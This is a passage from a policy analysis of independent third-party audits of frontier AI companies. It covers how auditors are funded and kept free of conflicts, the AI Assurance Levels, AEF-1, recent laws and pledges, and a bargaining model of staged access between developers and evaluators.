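Someone other than the developer would have to hold the money for such a scheme to be credible. The main worry in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body for both accreditation and funding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent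 Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, distributing it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate tasks. Separating these tasks seems wise, because an evaluator could depend on a fund's managers just as it now depends on a developer.

Until such a fund exists, contracts can limit auditors' financial dependence on developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Brundage and colleagues add that lead auditors shouldn't hold shares in the company they audit. They note that in other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees can raise doubts about the auditor's independence. AI evaluators may find it hard to stay below those levels because there are so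 few frontier developers.

### How much confidence should a review give?

A reader also needs to know how much confidence a clean report deserves. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade that confidence, while the three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
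|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Capabilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months gathering direct evidence, repeating some internal tests and interviewing staff | Problems in areas it didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
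| AAL-3, high | Has white-box access to all models and watches major decisions as they happen, over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with inspections and checks on the hardware, that the company isn't deceiving it | Evasion techniques unknown to the people who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year |

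Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the levels also make it harder for an auditor to oversell a shallow audit.

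The levels suit a staged protocol because the evaluator can state at each stage which level its evidence supports. METR's current work at Anthropic gives it a far broader view of the company than AAL-1 requires, but the work doesn't reach AAL-3 because METR has no access to model architecture.

A level can also lapse. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lose its status when those conditions change. They also warn that a conclusion can be right about one system but misleading about the company, which may be using a riskier model internally. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. Since caution alone can explain a refusal, the standard for "adequate justification" must let a cautious developer explain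 itself, for example by offering the same evidence on its own premises.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that the evaluator have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and cite AEF-1 in support of evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods. Standard terms make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor, and they save both sides negotiating time. But "sufficient" does not specify how deep that access must be, which bold and cautious developers are most likely to dispute.

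Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard doesn't secure real independence. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor's control. In his example, an evaluator receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the review and worries about losing the job and future invitations if he is critical.

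A contract can ban job offers during a review and for some time afterwards. Future access is harder to deal with, because gates that don't depend on the findings protect an evaluator only until the last stage. After that, the developer still decides whether to sign another agreement.

### What the law changes

Law can change a developer's disagreement point. In the running example, the cautious developer would accept full access if refusing led to a fine or delay worth 0.50, just as it would if refusing led to an equal loss of reputation.

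A penalty also changes the terms for developers that would have agreed anyway. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the concession that the cautious developer gets for full access would fall from 0.69 to about 0.43 with a penalty of 0.50. The law strengthens the evaluator's bargaining position even if nobody pays the fine. The cautious developer is worse off, but the public may still gain.

The European Union's code of practice expects companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) or more innovative access (AL3). A developer that prefers black-box tests and an evaluator that wants white-box access can therefore both call their preference "appropriate". Until regulators settle the word's meaning, the code mainly makes it harder for developers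 to offer no access.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that sets standards for independent verification organisations (SB 813) and another that creates a registry of evaluators (AB 1405), according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He left the harder question of whether the most powerful AI developers should have to admit embedded evaluators to a group of experts, who were due to advise in November. Standards and a registry can keep unqualified evaluators out of the market, but they do little to change what a developer gets by refusing access, and a developer can still choose the most lenient evaluator in the registry.

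The White House Accord is weaker still as a threat. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, but the steps are voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A company that breaks the pledge risks embarrassment, and a company can claim to have kept it by hiring an evaluator for a shallow review. NPR also reports that without uniform rules, evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess.

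A badly written law could reverse this imbalance. Bucknall and colleagues warn that requiring developers to give evaluators access could seriously compromise the security of models if lawmakers neglected developers' need for privacy. Legally required access therefore needs the same gates as voluntary access. A court or regulator could enforce these gates, which neither the developer nor the auditor can do alone.

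### Four pairings

In the running example, 5% of evaluators are opportunists with a discount factor of 0.8. The developer has a discount factor of 0.95 and gains 1 only when the evaluator reaches full access. A leak exposes everything opened so far, and an opportunist that escapes detection stays and takes what each new stage adds. The table gives the developer's average result, discounted to the start of the review.

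| Pairing | Full access at once | Protocol, half of leaks detected | Protocol, one leak in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold developer, trustworthy evaluator | +1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Cautious developer, trustworthy evaluator | No deal | +0.77 | No deal |
| Bold developer, opportunist | −9 | −3.8 | −6.6 |
| Cautious developer, opportunist | No deal | −3.8 | No deal |

When a bold developer meets a trustworthy evaluator, the protocol only delays a review that would have gone well, and the delay lowers the developer's payoff by 0.23. Neither side can prove at the start that the delay is unnecessary. A cautious developer and a trustworthy evaluator gain the most, because they would have no agreement without stages.

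Under the protocol, an opportunist does less damage to a bold developer, because the developer often catches the opportunist early. But the protocol also makes access acceptable to cautious developers, who would otherwise have refused it, and so exposes some of them to losses from opportunists.

If developers detect half of all leaks, the bold one values the protocol at +0.54 and the cautious one at +0.39 before they know which evaluator they have. If they detect one in ten, the values fall to +0.40 and −0.07. The bold developer would then do better by granting full access at once, and the cautious one narrowly refuses to start. It would have accepted the small first stage alone, but binding gates commit it to the larger stages. It would take part if it could leave after any stage, but the evaluator would then have no assurance of reaching the depth of access it needs.

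Patient opportunists defeat the schedule even if detection is perfect. To an evaluator with a discount factor of 0.95, a strike is worth 0.77 at the last stage and 0.33 at the first, so it behaves well for 100 business days and then takes everything it can. The developer would need 22 increases in access instead of five to expose it early. Security measures that limit what anyone can copy are a better defence against such an evaluator than a slower schedule.

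The protocol also can't produce an agreement when a trustworthy but demanding evaluator needs deeper access than a cautious developer can tolerate. The two would still need better security, a concession from the evaluator, or a law that made refusal less attractive.

Even a successful review may come too late, because the developer may have released or replaced the model by the time the evaluator reaches full access. Letting trust carry over to the next model helps, but that model may be so much more dangerous that the same access is far riskier. The developer would then have to move the evaluator back a stage or two without treating that as a punishment.
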